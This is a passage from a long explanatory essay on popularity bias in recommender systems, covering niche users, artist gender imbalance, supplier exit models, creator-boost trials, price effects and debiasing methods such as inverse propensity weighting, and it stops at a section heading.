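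A user who has rated 30 obscure films and 70 popular ones might expect a similar mix in his recommendations. In *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, Abdollahpouri, Burke and colleagues (2019) compared the two mixes for 6,040 MovieLens users, counting the top 20% of films by popularity as popular. They defined niche users as the fifth of users whose ratings included the lowest share of popular films. More than half of the films these users had rated were unpopular. Four algorithms, tuned to have similar accuracy, all recommended a higher share of popular films than users had rated, and the gap was largest for niche users.

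Part of that result follows from arithmetic. If a recommender gave everyone the same ten hits, people whose own choices were least popular would always have the largest gap. So the gap shows that the algorithms personalised too little, but it doesn't measure how much worse the recommendations were.

Kowald (2025), in *Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain*, studied accuracy using data on music, films and anime. Each dataset had three groups of 1,000 users, sorted by their interest in popular items. The table shows the average error of a neighbour-based collaborative filter in predicting users' ratings or, for music, a listening score from 1 to 1,000. It also shows the popularity lift for films, meaning how much more popular the recommended films were than those in users' own histories.

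| | Least interest in popular items | Middle | Most interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error, films (1–5 stars) | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Error, anime (1–10) | 1.37 | 1.34 | 1.31 |
| Error, music (1–1,000) | 54.3 | 46.8 | 49.8 |
| Popularity lift, films | 64% | 37% | 20% |

The group with the least interest in popular items had the largest errors in all three datasets, and also when a second algorithm was used. The differences are statistically significant but not large, and a gap of 0.08 stars would be hard to notice. In music, the group with the most mainstream taste also had larger errors than the middle group. *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Book Recommendation* (2022) reports that most of the algorithms tested gave less accurate recommendations to readers with niche or diverse tastes.

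These findings depend on the data and the algorithm. *On the challenges of studying bias in Recommender Systems* (2024) examines the neighbour-based method that Kowald used and shows that, on synthetic datasets, popularity bias appeared or disappeared depending on the data's characteristics and the method's settings.

Researchers from Amazon Music and the University of Amsterdam found that a recommender can also favor items less popular than the ones its users choose. Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, tested a transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) that predicts a user's next choice from their past choices in order. They calculated what share of a user's history was less popular than the typical recommended item, so a perfect match would give 50%. The match was close on one of their four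 datasets. On the other three the share was generally lower, at about 45%, which means the model recommended items slightly less popular than the ones people had chosen. When the researchers steered every user's recommendations away from popular items by the same amount, the mismatch more than doubled on two datasets and shrank on only one.

One of those datasets was the same million MovieLens ratings that Abdollahpouri and colleagues had used, so a difference in data cannot explain the disagreement. The two studies used different models and list lengths. Schirmer and colleagues measured mismatch over the top 100 recommendations, which reach further down the ranking than the top ten that Abdollahpouri and colleagues used. The 45% is also an average over all users, so niche users could still have received items that were too popular for them.

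Liu, Weis and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations*, studied active users who favor unpopular items in three public datasets: check-ins from the location app Gowalla, business reviews from Yelp and book reviews from Amazon. They counted users as active if they had more than the median number of interactions, and as niche if the average popularity of their items was below the median. Active niche users were 23% to 26% of all users but accounted for 39% to 45% of interactions.

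To measure how useful these people's records were, they trained a graph model on a random fifth of users, added records from one type of user at a time and checked how well the model predicted hidden choices by the original fifth. Records from active niche users raised overall accuracy the most on all three datasets, and raised accuracy for niche users by up to 10%. Active niche users therefore have a second possible complaint, because their data improves other people's recommendations.

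It is unclear whether they get less in return. With a standard graph model on Amazon data, the share of hidden choices that appeared in the top 20 was 10% lower for niche users than for all users. It was about the same on Yelp and 11% higher on Gowalla. This comparison includes all niche users, active or not. Niche users are therefore often worse off, but not everywhere, so a service would have to check its own system.

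### Women in music

Music listening data are skewed by gender before any recommender uses them. An analysis of Last.fm users in *Fair Community Detection and Structure Learning in Heterogeneous Graphical Models* (2021) found that, for about 80% of users, women made up less than a fifth of the artists they listened to. Shakespeare, Porcaro and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Artist Gender Bias in Music Recommendation*, found that collaborative filters passed on the gender imbalance in listening data. The filters also did this in a simulation where listeners preferred women, so they reproduced the majority preference rather than favoring men as such.

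Whether a recommender treats a group of artists unfairly depends on the standard of fairness. Suppose that women record 35% of the songs in a genre and get 20% of past plays and 20% of recommendations. This is fair if recommendations should be proportional to relevance and past plays measure relevance. If every song should get equal exposure, women should get 35% of recommendations. The choice between these standards depends largely on why women got 20% of the plays. If radio stations and streaming services had rarely played their songs, the 20% partly reflects that earlier treatment, and a recommender that matches it continues the disadvantage.

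Recommendations might also change what people choose for themselves. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2021) describes a study of a streaming service in which male artists dominated both the recommended streams and those users picked themselves. Users who heard more women artists through recommendations also picked them more often. This correlation would appear even if recommendations had no influence, because recommenders learn from what people pick.

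Music recommenders can also treat women listeners unfairly. *Analyzing Item Popularity Bias of Music Recommender Systems* (2021) tested seven algorithms on Last.fm listening histories, and most of them intensified popularity bias for women. SLIM was the only personalised algorithm that did not, according to Kowald's later summary of the research in *Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2024). The film simulation by Mansoury and colleagues, which also affected women more than men, suggests a reason. Women supplied a minority of the ratings in that simulation, and a collaborative filter learns mostly from the majority.

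Countries can be treated unfairly too. Lesota, Geiger and Walder (2024), in *Oh, Behave!*, simulated repeated retraining on Last.fm data and found that most models reduced the share of music by artists from the listener's own country. In the long run, this affected listeners in less represented countries, such as Finland, the most. Some models kept the average shares of American and local music steady but still recommended the wrong mix for particular countries.

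Apart from the streaming study and the film simulation, all of this evidence comes from running standard algorithms on public Last.fm data. It shows how a recommender can pass on an imbalance, but not how much exposure women get on any large service today.

### Does anyone have a claim to exposure?

Someone could accept all these measurements and still deny that a service owes anybody anything, for instance because popular items may simply be better. *Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (Carnovalini, Rodà and Wiggins, 2025) accepts that quality explains part of the lead that popular items have, but argues that deserving items still lose out. The Music Lab experiments support both points, because quality reliably predicted success only for the best and worst songs. Popularity is therefore decent evidence of quality at the extremes and poor evidence for the large group in between. Even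 a perfect sort by quality would give an item scoring 0.80 an exposure of 1.00 and an item scoring 0.79 an exposure of 0.63. That gap is a problem if rewards ought to match merit, but not if the service's only job is to give each user the best pick.

A second objection is that songs and books have no rights. Singh and Joachims partly agree. They see little reason to give strong rights to library books when a reader is searching for one, but good reason to give them to job applicants. The claim to fair treatment belongs to a person, and it is presumably stronger when her income depends on the ranking and she has few other ways to reach an audience. For example, a working musician on a dominant streaming service has a better case than the estate of a long-dead novelist.

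If the claim to fair exposure belongs to people rather than items, it is a mistake to count exposure per item. Equal exposure per song gives an artist with 200 songs 200 times as much as an artist with one. If each artist gets equal exposure instead, the second artist's only song gets as much as the first artist's 200 songs combined. Biega and colleagues point out that adding up relevance by brand would give larger organisations more exposure, and they leave policymakers to decide whether that is fair.

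Much of the tail also appeals to few people. Elberse's DVD customers rated obscure films lower than popular ones, and Netflix's improved recommender did not move viewing to its least popular titles. Equal exposure works badly for such items. Singh and Joachims imagine lowering the relevance of the three women in their example to between 0.01 and 0.03. Equal exposure would still require the same ranking, and users would lose about a fifth of their relevance-weighted exposure.

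Showing items in proportion to their appeal fails in a large catalogue. Suppose one song appeals to 30% of listeners and 10,000 others appeal to 1% each. The popular song then gets 0.3% of all exposure, and the average song shown appeals to only about 1.1% of listeners. A narrower claim to exposure is better. Another of Singh and Joachims's examples concerns fair access to "willing listeners". A musician whose work appeals to 1% of people can reasonably ask the service to look for that 1%, but not to play her songs to everyone else.

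The most difficult objection is that nobody knows an item's true relevance. According to *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* (2023), work on fair ranking leaves "worthiness" undefined and often uses relevance instead. Singh and Joachims assume that true relevance is known, but a service has only estimates from its log. In the earlier example of two films that each appealed to one viewer in ten, treating blanks as refusals gave estimates of 10% and 1%. A proportional rule would then give the first film ten times the exposure of the second, and this would count as fair in an audit that used the same estimates. De Pasquale and colleagues cite research in which models underestimated items linked to minority users, niche interests and creators who had received little exposure.

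Accurate estimates can have a similar problem, because they may measure prejudice. Singh and Joachims note that the men's small lead in their example could come from 3% of employers being biased against women, but they do not address that problem. Estimates based on listeners who skip songs by women would have the same problem.

The two usual responses to suspect estimates are to give items equal exposure, as Biega and colleagues suggest, and to correct the estimates statistically. Equal exposure is reasonable for a short list of plausible candidates but not for a whole catalogue. Statistical correction works only if the log contains some data on how people respond to items the service rarely displays. Neither approach justifies a claim of fairness based on uncorrected clicks.

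Users never agreed to accept worse recommendations to help suppliers. They give a service their money or attention in return for good recommendations, and a service that gives them worse ones without saying so breaks that understanding. Some advocates of promoting unpopular items reply that users benefit later, because suppliers without an audience eventually leave, but that is a prediction about the market and doesn't address what anyone deserves. A more direct reply is that users never agreed to the current ranking either, and that it already serves the company's goals as well as theirs.

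The size of the subsidy also matters. When items are nearly tied, alternating them lowers ranking quality for users by only 0.14%, and most of what B gains comes from A. The supplier of A therefore has a stronger objection than the users do, though her item was better by only one user in a hundred. When the relevance is 0.80 against 0.20, users lose 12% of ranking quality and would be right to object. Biega and colleagues allow for this by letting the service limit how much quality any single ranking may lose.

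## Does concentration drive suppliers away and damage the market?

Someone who thinks a service owes its suppliers nothing might still worry about concentration, because users could end up paying for it. The argument has five steps:

1. The recommender gives most of the exposure to a few suppliers.
2. The other suppliers earn less, or get less response from an audience.
3. Some of them produce less, and some stop altogether.
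4. The service has less variety to recommend.
5. Users, especially those with unusual tastes, get worse recommendations than before.

Zhan, Christakopoulou and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Content Provider Aware Recommender Systems*, give roughly this argument for recommenders that take suppliers into account.

Any of the steps can fail. A supplier can lose market share and still sell more, as in the earlier example where good recommendations doubled total sales. A hobbyist may keep posting with hardly any audience. And if someone equally good replaces each supplier who quits, users lose nothing.

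### A supplier who needs a minimum audience

Mladenov, Creager and colleagues (2020) modelled this argument in *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems*. In their model, each supplier needs a certain audience in every period and leaves for good if the recommender sends fewer people. An ordinary recommender does not account for this and sends each user to whichever supplier suits her best in the current period, a policy they call myopic.

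In a hypothetical service with two suppliers, A and B, 100 users each make one visit per period. Eighty users get a value of 1 from A and 0.8 from B. The other twenty get 1 from B and 0.4 from A. A will stay however few visits it gets, but B needs at least 25 per period to stay.

If everyone gets their favourite, the total value in the first period is 100. But B gets only 20 visits, so it leaves, and its 20 fans have to use A instead. The total then drops to 80 + 20 × 0.4 = 88 in every later period. The service could instead send five of A's users to B in every period, for a total of 75 + 5 × 0.8 + 20 = 99 each time.

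| | First period | Every later period |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets their favourite | 100 | 88 |
| Five of A's users go to B | 99 | 99 |

The second policy costs 1 at the start and gains 11 in every period after that.

The result depends on how many people want B. If only two users prefer it, keeping it in business takes 23 of A's users, and the total is 75 + 23 × 0.8 + 2 = 95.4. Letting B leave gives a higher total of 98 + 2 × 0.4 = 98.8. In general, if $k$ users prefer B, losing it lowers the total by $0.6k$ per period and keeping it lowers the total by $0.2(25-k)$, so B is worth keeping here if at least seven users prefer it. The model therefore supports subsidies for suppliers with a modest but devoted following, but not for every supplier in the long tail.

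For a whole catalogue, the recommender chooses the share $\pi_{uc}$ of user $u$'s visits that go to supplier $c$, so as to maximise

$$\sum_u \sum_c \pi_{uc}\, r(u,c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_u \pi_{uc} \ge \nu_c \ \text{ for every supplier } c \text{ it uses},$$

where $r(u,c)$ is the value of the match and $\nu_c$ is the audience that the supplier needs. Only users' value appears in the sum, so any help for suppliers is a by-product. The problem resembles that of a supermarket chain deciding which branches to keep open, where each closure sends some customers further from home.

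Mladenov and colleagues compared the two policies in simulated markets. When some topics were popular and others niche, about 34 suppliers survived on average under the myopic policy and 42 under the long-run policy. Users' average shortfall from a perfect match was 40% smaller under the long-run policy. The gap in supplier survival was smaller when interest was spread evenly over topics, with 44 surviving under the myopic policy and 48 under the long-run policy.

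In the simulations, the long-run policy made some of the best-served users worse off. In one of Mladenov and colleagues' small examples, achieving the highest total benefit requires one user to lose eight times as much as each of nine other users gains. They suggest adding a penalty for the largest individual loss, and a service could make that penalty as large as it liked.

The result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The recommender has full information about everyone's tastes and every supplier's threshold. A supplier who misses the threshold removes all its content and never returns, and no new suppliers enter. In practice, a musician who gives up usually leaves her songs in the catalogue. Whether the model describes a real market depends mostly on how suppliers respond to losing attention.

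### What creators earn

Platforms rarely publish what their creators earn, so Strauss, Yang and Mazzucato (2025), in *"Rich-Get-Richer"?*, bought data from Patreon, a site where fans pay creators a monthly subscription. Patreon does little to help people discover creators, so earnings there depend on the audience a creator has built on YouTube, Instagram or another platform. The data cover 104,719 creators in March of 2018, 2021 and 2024. Strauss and colleagues kept only creators who used a single social media platform, or none besides Patreon, and who earned more than $10 a month.

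They described the top of the distribution with a power law, in which the share of creators earning more than $x$ is proportional to $x^{-(\alpha-1)}$. If $\alpha$ is 2, a tenth as many creators earn over $10,000 as earn over $1,000. A lower $\alpha$ means that more of the money is at the very top. On Instagram, $\alpha$ fell from about 2.1 in 2021 to 1.84 in 2024. Within the range that follows the power law, about one in 13 of the creators who earned more than a given amount in 2021 also earned more than ten times that amount, compared with one in seven in 2024. Earnings also became more concentrated on YouTube, Twitch and Facebook. Platforms with more concentrated earnings tended to have lower average and median earnings.

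We would expect this if recommenders had become more important and favoured creators who were already popular. Instagram, for instance, has moved from showing people the accounts they follow towards recommending others. But a creator's Patreon income is the product of her audience, the share of it that subscribes and what each subscriber pays, and Strauss and colleagues observed only the income. The mix of creators may also have changed. The researchers treat recommendations as one plausible cause among several. The data are also weaker at the top of the distribution, which $\alpha$ describes, because creators can keep their earnings private and those with the most subscribers do so most often. Strauss and colleagues therefore had to estimate many of the largest incomes.

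Even if recommenders concentrated these earnings, it isn't clear that anyone left as a result. Facebook was the only platform with fewer of these creators in 2024 than in 2021. On YouTube, Instagram and Twitch, the number did not fall even though earnings became more concentrated. These are net figures, so many creators could have left while at least as many joined.

Income may also not explain why most creators stay or leave. The median creator on YouTube earned $47 a month from Patreon, and the highest median for any platform was $72. Creators also earn from advertising and sponsorship, but few at that level can be making a living. Their decision to continue probably depends more on whether anyone watches and responds.

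### Do creators produce more when more people see them?

Several platforms have tested this by giving randomly chosen creators extra exposure. Lada, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling*, describe a trial at Facebook, where they worked. They picked 2% of producers at random and showed those producers' posts to more of their followers. Compared with another random 2%, these producers received 26% more likes and 9% more comments but posted only 0.19% more.

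The effect varied somewhat among producers. Lada and colleagues trained a model to predict which producers would respond, then split them into two groups by the most informative characteristic. One group increased its posting by 0.11% (margin of error 0.17) and the other by 1.5% (margin of error 1.1), so even the more responsive group posted only slightly more.

Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak (2026), in *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?*, found a similar pattern on Twitter. In a trial with 4.9 million users, Twitter ranked some people's posts higher for two weeks. Each additional like, reply or retweet led the average user to spend about 8.4 seconds longer on the platform over the following two weeks. For the most responsive 1%, the increase was more than two minutes, about 19 times the median. These users had more followers and older accounts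 than most, but used Twitter less regularly. Extra engagement also led people to post more.

Small creators seem to react more strongly. In *Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development*, Hu, Huang and Zhang analysed a two-week trial in 2022 on a large Asian short-video platform, covering 960,401 creators with fewer than 1,000 followers each. The platform gave half of them a higher weight in its ranking, which brought them 266% more exposure than the others. These creators uploaded 5.87% more videos, and viewers liked and commented on them at about the same rate as before. They also gained nearly four times as many new followers, which should bring them some extra viewers after the boost ends.

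Hu and colleagues report that the boost had a larger effect on the more popular of these small creators and suggest that platforms concentrate support on them. The popular creators did add more videos each, but they already uploaded far more, and the estimates imply that their output rose by only about 3%, against about 6% for the rest. Supporting the popular ones would therefore give a platform the most extra videos per creator, but the percentages are probably the better guide if the aim is to keep people from giving up.

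A sudden surge of attention can have a much larger effect. Srinivasan (2023) found that people whose posts went viral more than doubled their output for a month. In a separate experiment on Reddit, he used bots to add AI-written comments to randomly chosen posts, and the people who received them posted more. Both results suggest that the first bits of attention matter a great deal to a producer and that further attention quickly matters less. If so, moving some attention from stars to beginners should raise total output, since the stars' output would barely fall. This might also explain why Facebook's producers, who already had followers, responded so weakly.

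These trials are an imperfect test of the exit argument. A boosted creator gains exposure that other creators lose. Mummalaneni and colleagues point out that boosting everyone equally would leave the ranking unchanged, so the effect on a few chosen creators does not show what a platform-wide policy would do. The trials also measured gains in attention over a few weeks, while the exit argument concerns losses over months or years. A creator who would ignore a 26% rise in likes might still quit after a long decline.

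### Stars discourage some people and attract audiences for others

Concentration could also reduce production without taking exposure away from anyone, if people who see only polished videos by stars decide not to make their own. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, using a video platform with hundreds of millions of daily users. For eight days in January 2021, the platform stopped recommending a random 15% of its most popular creators to a tenth of its users. The average popularity of the creators these users saw fell by about a quarter. The users spent 1.34% less time watching and uploaded 2.71% more videos than a control group.

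Zeng and colleagues think that stars make the competition look too strong. People who watch less may instead have more time to film, though Zeng and colleagues' statistical model of how users divide their time does link the wish to make videos to the popularity of the creators they see. Either way, the extra uploads came with less viewing. The model suggests that this trade is worthwhile for the platform for some groups of users, but this doesn't show that it is worthwhile for the users themselves.

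Other evidence suggests that small creators would suffer without stars. Hu and colleagues summarise a study of the live-streaming site Twitch, which found that a star's departure led other streamers to put in less effort for several months, while viewers watched less. Another study they cite found that the remaining creators cut their contributions by 17% to 20% after a star left, mostly by making less rather than by quitting. Stars bring in viewers, some of whom go on to watch other creators. Zeng and colleagues' trial hid a few stars from some users for a week, which left that wider audience in place.

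### Steering creators towards neglected users

If creators respond to attention, a service can use it as an incentive. After its trial, Facebook gave each producer a score for how much engagement encourages them to post, and used the scores in its ranking. Lada and colleagues explain the reasoning with an example of two viewers, two producers and two periods. Each viewer gets a value of 0.9 from the first producer's post and 0.6 from the second's, and value in the second period counts for 80% as much. The first producer will post only once regardless, while the second will post again if at least one viewer engages. If the service shows both viewers the better post, the total value is 1.8, because neither producer posts again. If it shows one of them the weaker post, the value is 1.5 in the first period and 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 in the second, when both viewers see the second producer's new post,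 for a total of 2.46.

Zhan and colleagues' simulated recommender uses a similar idea. It scores each recommendation by the user's expected enjoyment plus the difference it makes to the supplier, so a newcomer who might otherwise quit gets a larger bonus than a star who will stay anyway. Nguyen (2025), in *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic*, shows in a theoretical model that a fixed amount of guaranteed attention does most to encourage good work when creators get it early. Some platforms reserve slots for new content, and the evidence on exploration covers how this affects uploads.

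All these schemes use some viewers' attention, such as that of the five users sent to B, to support content that others enjoy more. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) calls this cross-subsidisation and shows how an algorithm can raise quality by assigning some viewers content that is not worth their time. As noted in the discussion of fairness, those viewers never agreed to this.

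A different problem arises when creators chase the same audience. Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators*, simulated five creators and five users, one with central tastes and four with tastes further out in different directions. The best outcome was one creator for each user. But the creators adjusted by trial and error, and two settled on the central user, while another hovered between two outlying users and served neither well. When the platform halved the reward for serving the central user, the surplus creators moved outwards and covered the neglected users.

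To do this on a real platform, Yao and colleagues give each group of users a weight $w$ and update it regularly:

$$w_{\text{new}} \propto w_{\text{old}} \cdot e^{-\alpha \bar{\pi}},$$

where $\bar{\pi}$ is the group's average satisfaction and $\alpha$ sets the speed. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a group with satisfaction of 0.2 ends the first round with a weight 1.35 times that of a group with 0.8. The platform can then pay creators more for reaching heavily weighted groups, or it can change which videos those groups see.

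In 2024 Yao and colleagues reported a three-week trial of the second method on a large short-video platform, with no change to creators' pay. The platform normally showed a new video only to users for whom it ranked in the top 1% of new videos by predicted relevance. The trial loosened this limit for poorly served groups of users, so creators could reach them more easily. Each arm included 3% of creators and 3% of users, and those users saw only videos by creators in their own arm. This separation, which most trials on live platforms lack, lets creators' reactions feed back to the same users.

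The rate at which users liked videos rose by 1.13%, the number of topics each user watched rose by 0.71%, and new videos got 0.76% more exposure. The gain in like rate was smallest, at 0.43%, in the few largest groups of users, but it did not rise steadily as the groups got smaller. Yao and colleagues conclude that many creators began to make more content for niche groups. Their data do not establish this, because wider matching could have raised the like rate with the same videos. The direct evidence on creators is slight. The number active each day rose by 0.17% among those with more than 1,000 followers and by 0.06% among the rest. Among the more popular creators, the change went from −0.2% in the first week to +0.48% in the third, so a longer trial might have found a larger effect.

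### Would viewers miss the small creators?

Hu and colleagues also tested whether users lose out when variety shrinks, the last step of the argument. In December 2022, the same Asian platform hid half of all videos by small creators from 4.5 million viewers for eleven days, while 9.1 million others saw the normal service. Watching time rose by 0.33%, though it should have fallen if small creators matter to viewers.

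Small creators, as defined here, make up about 99% of all creators on the platform. Viewers watched at least 90% of a small creator's video in 16% of views, compared with 36% for other creators. Hiding half of the small creators' videos therefore slightly improved the average recommendation.

The most active viewers, a small minority who account for 42% of viewing time, reacted differently. Hu and colleagues report that they watched less when the platform hid the videos. The difference between active and less active viewers is statistically significant, but the estimated fall for active viewers alone is only about 0.1% and could easily be chance, given the reported margins of error. Active viewers also watched slightly fewer categories of video than they would have otherwise, which fits the idea that they value variety. Hu and colleagues infer that platforms need small creators to keep their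 heaviest users, but the evidence for this is weak.

An eleven-day trial also misses the main reason a platform might want beginners, which is that some become stars. Hiding their videos from some viewers for a few days doesn't reduce future talent, because everyone else can still see them. If the whole platform hid them for years, viewers might notice the loss of talent.

### Higher prices and better matches

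Concentration can hurt buyers even if no seller leaves, because sellers with less competition can charge more. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2024) review their simulations of this in *Artificial intelligence recommendations*. Many consumers each choose one product from a range of substitutes, such as travel guides to California. Without a recommender, each consumer inspects guides in random order, spends a little time on each, and stops when looking further no longer seems worthwhile. With a recommender, a collaborative filter trained on a sparse table of ratings first shows her the guide it predicts she will like best, and she can buy it or start searching. Sellers set their prices in response.

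The recommender saved search effort and led people to guides they might never have found, raising the expected benefit to a user by up to 6%. It also turned some products into superstars and raised prices by up to 16%. Prices probably rose because a shopper who sees a good match first has little reason to look at alternatives, so the seller can charge more before losing her. When Calvano and colleagues trained the filter on ratings that earlier recommendations had generated, concentration rose further, but the effect of this feedback loop was secondary.

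Calvano and colleagues found that consumers gain as a recommender gets more data, but only up to a point, after which further data hurts them because price rises outweigh better matches. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a shopper without a recommender finds a guide worth $20 to her, pays $10 and spends time worth $2, leaving a net benefit of $8. With a recommender, she finds a guide worth $20.40, pays $11 and spends time worth $1, so her net benefit rises to $8.40. With much more data, the recommender finds her a guide worth $20.60 and her time costs only 90 cents, but the price rises to $11.60 and her net benefit falls to $8.10.

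In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Recommendations and Competition* (2023), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues found a positive net effect on consumers under model settings they consider reasonable. Calvano (2026) still reports this conclusion in *AI, Algorithmic Recommendations and Competition*. Calvano and colleagues also simulated a ban on personalisation, in which the platform must recommend the same products to everyone. Prices fell, but matches got so much worse that consumers lost overall.

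A platform that sells its own products has a reason to push them, and the simulations suggest that this harms rivals more than shoppers. Manipulated recommendations tended to lower the price of the favoured product, so in competition law terms the conduct looks more like excluding competitors than exploiting customers. If the excluded competitors later leave the market, though, the price might rise again. The model does not cover this, and Calvano and colleagues leave entry and exit for future research.

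The price effect also requires items to be priced individually. Netflix and Spotify subscribers pay the same whatever they choose, so a recommendation cannot make a film or song more expensive. Subscribers still benefit from better matches, and any harm would have to come through the subscription price or the range of works on offer.

### New works keep arriving

The size of today's catalogues is the most obvious evidence against a shortage of suppliers. Rhapsody had about 735,000 tracks in 2004, while Calvano and colleagues report that Apple Music and Spotify each have more than 100 million. In *Artificial Intelligence Algorithmic Recommendation and Competition*, Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2025) report 26 billion videos on YouTube and 353 million products on Amazon's marketplace. Zeng and colleagues cite figures of about 3.7 million new YouTube videos a day in 2024. Digital tools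 have made recording and distributing a work so cheap that many people do it with little hope of an audience.

Total supply has kept growing despite any departures by suppliers. This considerably weakens the argument that concentration damages the market by driving suppliers away, because the harm in Mladenov and colleagues' model comes from suppliers that nobody replaces. However, a larger catalogue does not necessarily give users more of what they want. The totals include old recordings, near-duplicates and a growing number of AI-made uploads, which platforms have begun to restrict. They also do not show how many works there would be if recommenders spread attention more evenly.

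In the two-supplier example, if an equally good newcomer replaces B as soon as it leaves, the service can give everyone their favourite and collect 100 in every period, compared with 99 if it protects B. If a replacement is available only some of the time, the average without protection is 88 plus 12 times the fraction of periods in which B or an equally good replacement is present. This exceeds 99 only if the fraction is above eleven twelfths, so protecting B is worthwhile unless replacements are nearly always available. When they are, constant turnover may suit users well but be miserable for suppliers.

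Dance clips and make-up tutorials are easy to replace, but a local newspaper, a documentary that takes three years to make or a publisher of textbooks in a minority language is much harder to replace, because costs are high and few people have the skills. The trials of how suppliers respond took place on social media and short-video platforms, where anyone with a phone can become a supplier, so the argument that concentration drives suppliers away is least likely to hold there.

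## Can the algorithm be corrected, and what does that cost?

In the two-supplier example, the service kept B in business by sending it five of A's users. A real service would have to change its recommender to do this. It can change the data before training, what the model learns during training, or the order of the list after scoring. All three kinds of correction use data the service already has and spread exposure. Mild versions have had only small downsides in tests. It is less clear whether the corrections improve recommendations, because results often depend on how researchers built the test.

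### Changing the data

A developer can even out the log by discarding some records of popular items or copying records of unpopular ones. Cutting a film's records from 10,000 viewings to 100 removes 99% of the model's evidence about who likes it. Copying adds no information and hides how little data there is. In the earlier click-rate example, the cautious formula ranked an item with 3 clicks in 12 showings below a well-tested rival that scored 14.9%. If every record of the item is copied so that it appears ten times, the item has 30 clicks in 120 showings, and the same formula gives it 20.6%, which is above the rival's score.

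*EquiRate* (Gulsoy et al., 2025) instead adds invented ratings to unpopular items. It measures how unevenly the logged ratings are spread across items, decides how many ratings to add to which items, and sets values that fit the real ratings. Several versions reduced popularity bias and made recommendations more diverse on three public datasets. But the paper compares methods mainly on its own index, which blends accuracy with novelty, diversity, coverage and fairness, so a method can score well while predicting people's choices less accurately. The invented ratings also provide no evidence that anyone would like the items.

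### Weighting clicks by the chance of being shown

Inverse propensity weighting keeps the log as it is and changes how much each click counts in training. An item's propensity is the chance that the service showed it to a given user. Suppose a service with 2,000 users showed item A to 1,000 of them and got 100 clicks, and showed item B to 20 and got 4 clicks. The propensities are 0.5 and 0.01. Dividing clicks by propensity estimates how many people would have clicked if everyone had seen the item:

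$$\text{A: } \frac{100}{0.5} = 200 \qquad\qquad \text{B: } \frac{4}{0.01} = 400$$

Each click on A now counts as two and each click on B as a hundred. A looks 25 times as appealing as B in the raw log, but after weighting, B looks twice as appealing as A.

One more click would raise A's estimate from 200 to 202, but B's from 400 to 500. Chance alone typically shifts A's estimate by about 19 in either direction and B's by about 179. If B appealed to only 10% of people, as A does, there would still be about a 13% chance that at least four of the 20 would click. This high variance is worst for the unpopular items that the method is meant to help.

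The sum also assumes that the service picked B's 20 viewers at random. If it picked the people most likely to enjoy B, 400 is too high. A careful correction therefore needs a separate propensity for each pair of user and item.

*Correcting Exposure Bias for Link Recommendation* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from academic citations. A machine learning researcher has a 90% chance of coming across a paper in her own field and a 60% chance of coming across one in physics, and would cite 80% of the papers she saw in either field. In the data, she cites 72% of the machine learning papers and 48% of the physics papers. Dividing these rates by her chances of seeing the papers, 0.9 and 0.6, gives 80% for both fields.

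One of their methods also gives less weight to missing citations, since a missing physics citation often means that she never saw the paper. It weights each missing citation by the probability that she saw the paper and chose not to cite it. With the true probabilities, the weight is 0.2/0.28 = 0.71 for machine learning and 0.2/0.52 = 0.38 for physics.

In practice the propensities are estimates, and guessing too low does more damage than guessing too high. For B, whose true propensity is 0.01, a guess of 0.05 gives 80 clicks, which is too low but closer to 400 than the raw count of 4. A guess of 0.004 gives 1,000, which is further from 400 than the raw count is. Gupta and colleagues show that, when links are rare, the correction reduces bias as long as no estimate falls below $\pi/(2-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the true propensity. For rarely shown items, this limit is about half the true propensity.

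Researchers who have only a log of clicks often estimate an item's propensity as its clicks divided by those of the most popular item. According to Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting*, this puts the propensities of unpopular items too low, because people also find things through friends or by exploring. They consider this more harmful than putting them too high. Weighting clicks by these estimates also gives every item the same total weight. In the example, A would get a propensity of 1 and B a propensity of 0.04, so both would have 100 weighted clicks. The correction therefore attributes every difference in popularity to exposure and none to quality.

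The usual way to reduce variance is clipping, which sets a minimum propensity. With a minimum of 0.05, one more click on B adds 20 to its estimate instead of 100. But clipping also lowers B's estimate to 80, which puts B below A again. Zhu and colleagues instead blend each propensity with the average for all items, which raises the small propensities and lowers the large ones. They also phase the weights in gradually during training. The table shows the share of users' hidden choices that appeared in the top 20 recommendations of a matrix factorization model, for four of their six datasets.

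| Dataset | No weights | Plain weights | Clipped | Blended and phased in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Books | 9.5% | 9.4% | 10.7% | 11.6% |
| Yelp | 4.6% | 4.5% | 5.6% | 6.3% |
| MovieLens-10M | 17.5% | 13.5% | 16.4% | 19.8% |
| Netflix | 13.9% | 10.0% | 13.6% | 16.5% |

Plain weights did not improve results on Amazon Books and Yelp, and made them much worse on the two film datasets. When Zhu and colleagues used LightGCN, the graph model described earlier, plain weights helped on Amazon Books and Yelp but still hurt on the film datasets. Blended weights did better than no weights in every case. They also weakened the link between an item's past popularity and how often the model recommended it.

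These gains depend on the test. Zhu and colleagues selected the hidden test choices so that every item appeared equally often, or roughly so for the film datasets. Real choices are not spread so evenly. They report that accuracy fell moderately on popular items and rose substantially on unpopular ones. A balanced test gives unpopular items far more weight than ordinary use would, so the same model might serve the average user worse.

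### Which part of popularity to remove

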